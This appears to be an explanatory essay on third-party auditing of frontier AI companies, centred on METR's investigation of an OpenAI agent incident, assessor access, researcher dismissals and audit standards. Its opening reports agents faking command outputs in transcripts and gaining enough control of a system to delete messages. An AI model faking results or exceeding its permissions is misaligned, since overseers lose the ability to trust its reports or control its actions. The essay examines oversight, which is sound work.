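- Agents had faked the output of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts. All the fakes that the investigators found were small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out better ones.
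- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By the day before, agents had gained enough control of the system to delete messages. The investigators thought deletion unlikely.
- They couldn't rerun anything on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

They also had far too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and its accounts of the agents' deceptions could be too charitable. They saw no case of it lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed one.

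OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. OpenAI's safeguards and the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation would have to look for those origins and could take weeks or months. A commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted OpenAI to give investigators the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. But Wijk and colleagues thought the extra data had greatly improved their report and that OpenAI had set a good precedent.

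### Who pays and who can cut

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and classified 68% as internal. Some outside evaluators received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 worth of free computing during the investigation. The investigators needed it to analyse the transcripts, so it was not really a gift. The prospect of future access may be a stronger influence. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

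Personal ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. NPR reported that METR has disclosed to readers that some staff on one project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the METR report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators had secured the right to describe the terms of their work, and they stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers who trust METR can therefore judge roughly how much the missing material matters.

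Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators broader rights in September 2026. He proposed placing them inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams and freedom to publish. Anthropic could remove sensitive or proprietary information but couldn't remove a finding for being unfavourable. Critics told Krywko that this wouldn't be enough. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial, and called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, also worries that auditors who share an office with employees will become their friends. But he argues that auditors need access to people above all, because nobody can make sense of a million documents alone. Both of his points seem right, so the contact that auditors need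 could also make them less independent.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same month, but the company's November agreements with its four assessors give narrower access. Apollo will work inside the company for four months, much longer than 20 business days, but OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve individual researchers and choose which employees they meet. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) One critic told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

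OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors, because OpenAI was not forced to invite them, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Some of the assignments resemble an audit more than others. According to ITPro, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which amounts to reviewing its methods. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish findings.

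### Three dismissals

Auditors depend on employees who are willing to talk. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to understand how the company assembled the data. Tomek Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In October 2026 it became public that OpenAI had dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

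In posts quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The three researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

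In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It described a breach of trust that went beyond what their letter mentioned, and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It gave no details, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

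Outsiders can't tell from this which account is right, or what OpenAI's policies allowed employees to tell METR. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now say less to an assessor. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, if an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Approved employees at least know they may talk, but an employee who wants to report a problem discreetly has a good reason not to contact the assessors.

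### Standards for auditors, and what companies do next

Some evaluators have tried to agree on common terms to ask for. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It calls for enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluators are testing, and recommends that they see relevant internal results and known weaknesses. Evaluators also answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Readers learned from such a disclosure that SecureBio had only four business days with Astra, but the standard couldn't get it more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and that changing this would take legal requirements.

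In *Frontier AI Auditing*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) proposes a scale for audits, which it defines as covering both the accuracy of a developer's safety claims and whether its practices meet relevant standards. The four AI Assurance Levels range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. A reader could use the level to judge how much to trust an auditor's approval. METR's investigation would probably rank low on this scale, since it lasted six days and relied on data that OpenAI supplied.

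Even a thorough audit can fail to change anything. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. Stephen Casper and his co-authors identified 179 findings that met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. They also looked for uptake of 211 adverse findings in public policy, and found some for 40 of them but only one case of binding action.

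Companies may have acted more often than this suggests. A response counted only if the company described a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly linked it to the finding, so a developer that fixed a problem without announcing it would count as not having responded. Outsiders can't distinguish an unannounced fix from no fix, which is why Casper and his co-authors want formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying the repairs. Public responses may also need to be checked. For example, the UK institute was unable to verify OpenAI's changes to GPT-5.5's safeguards.
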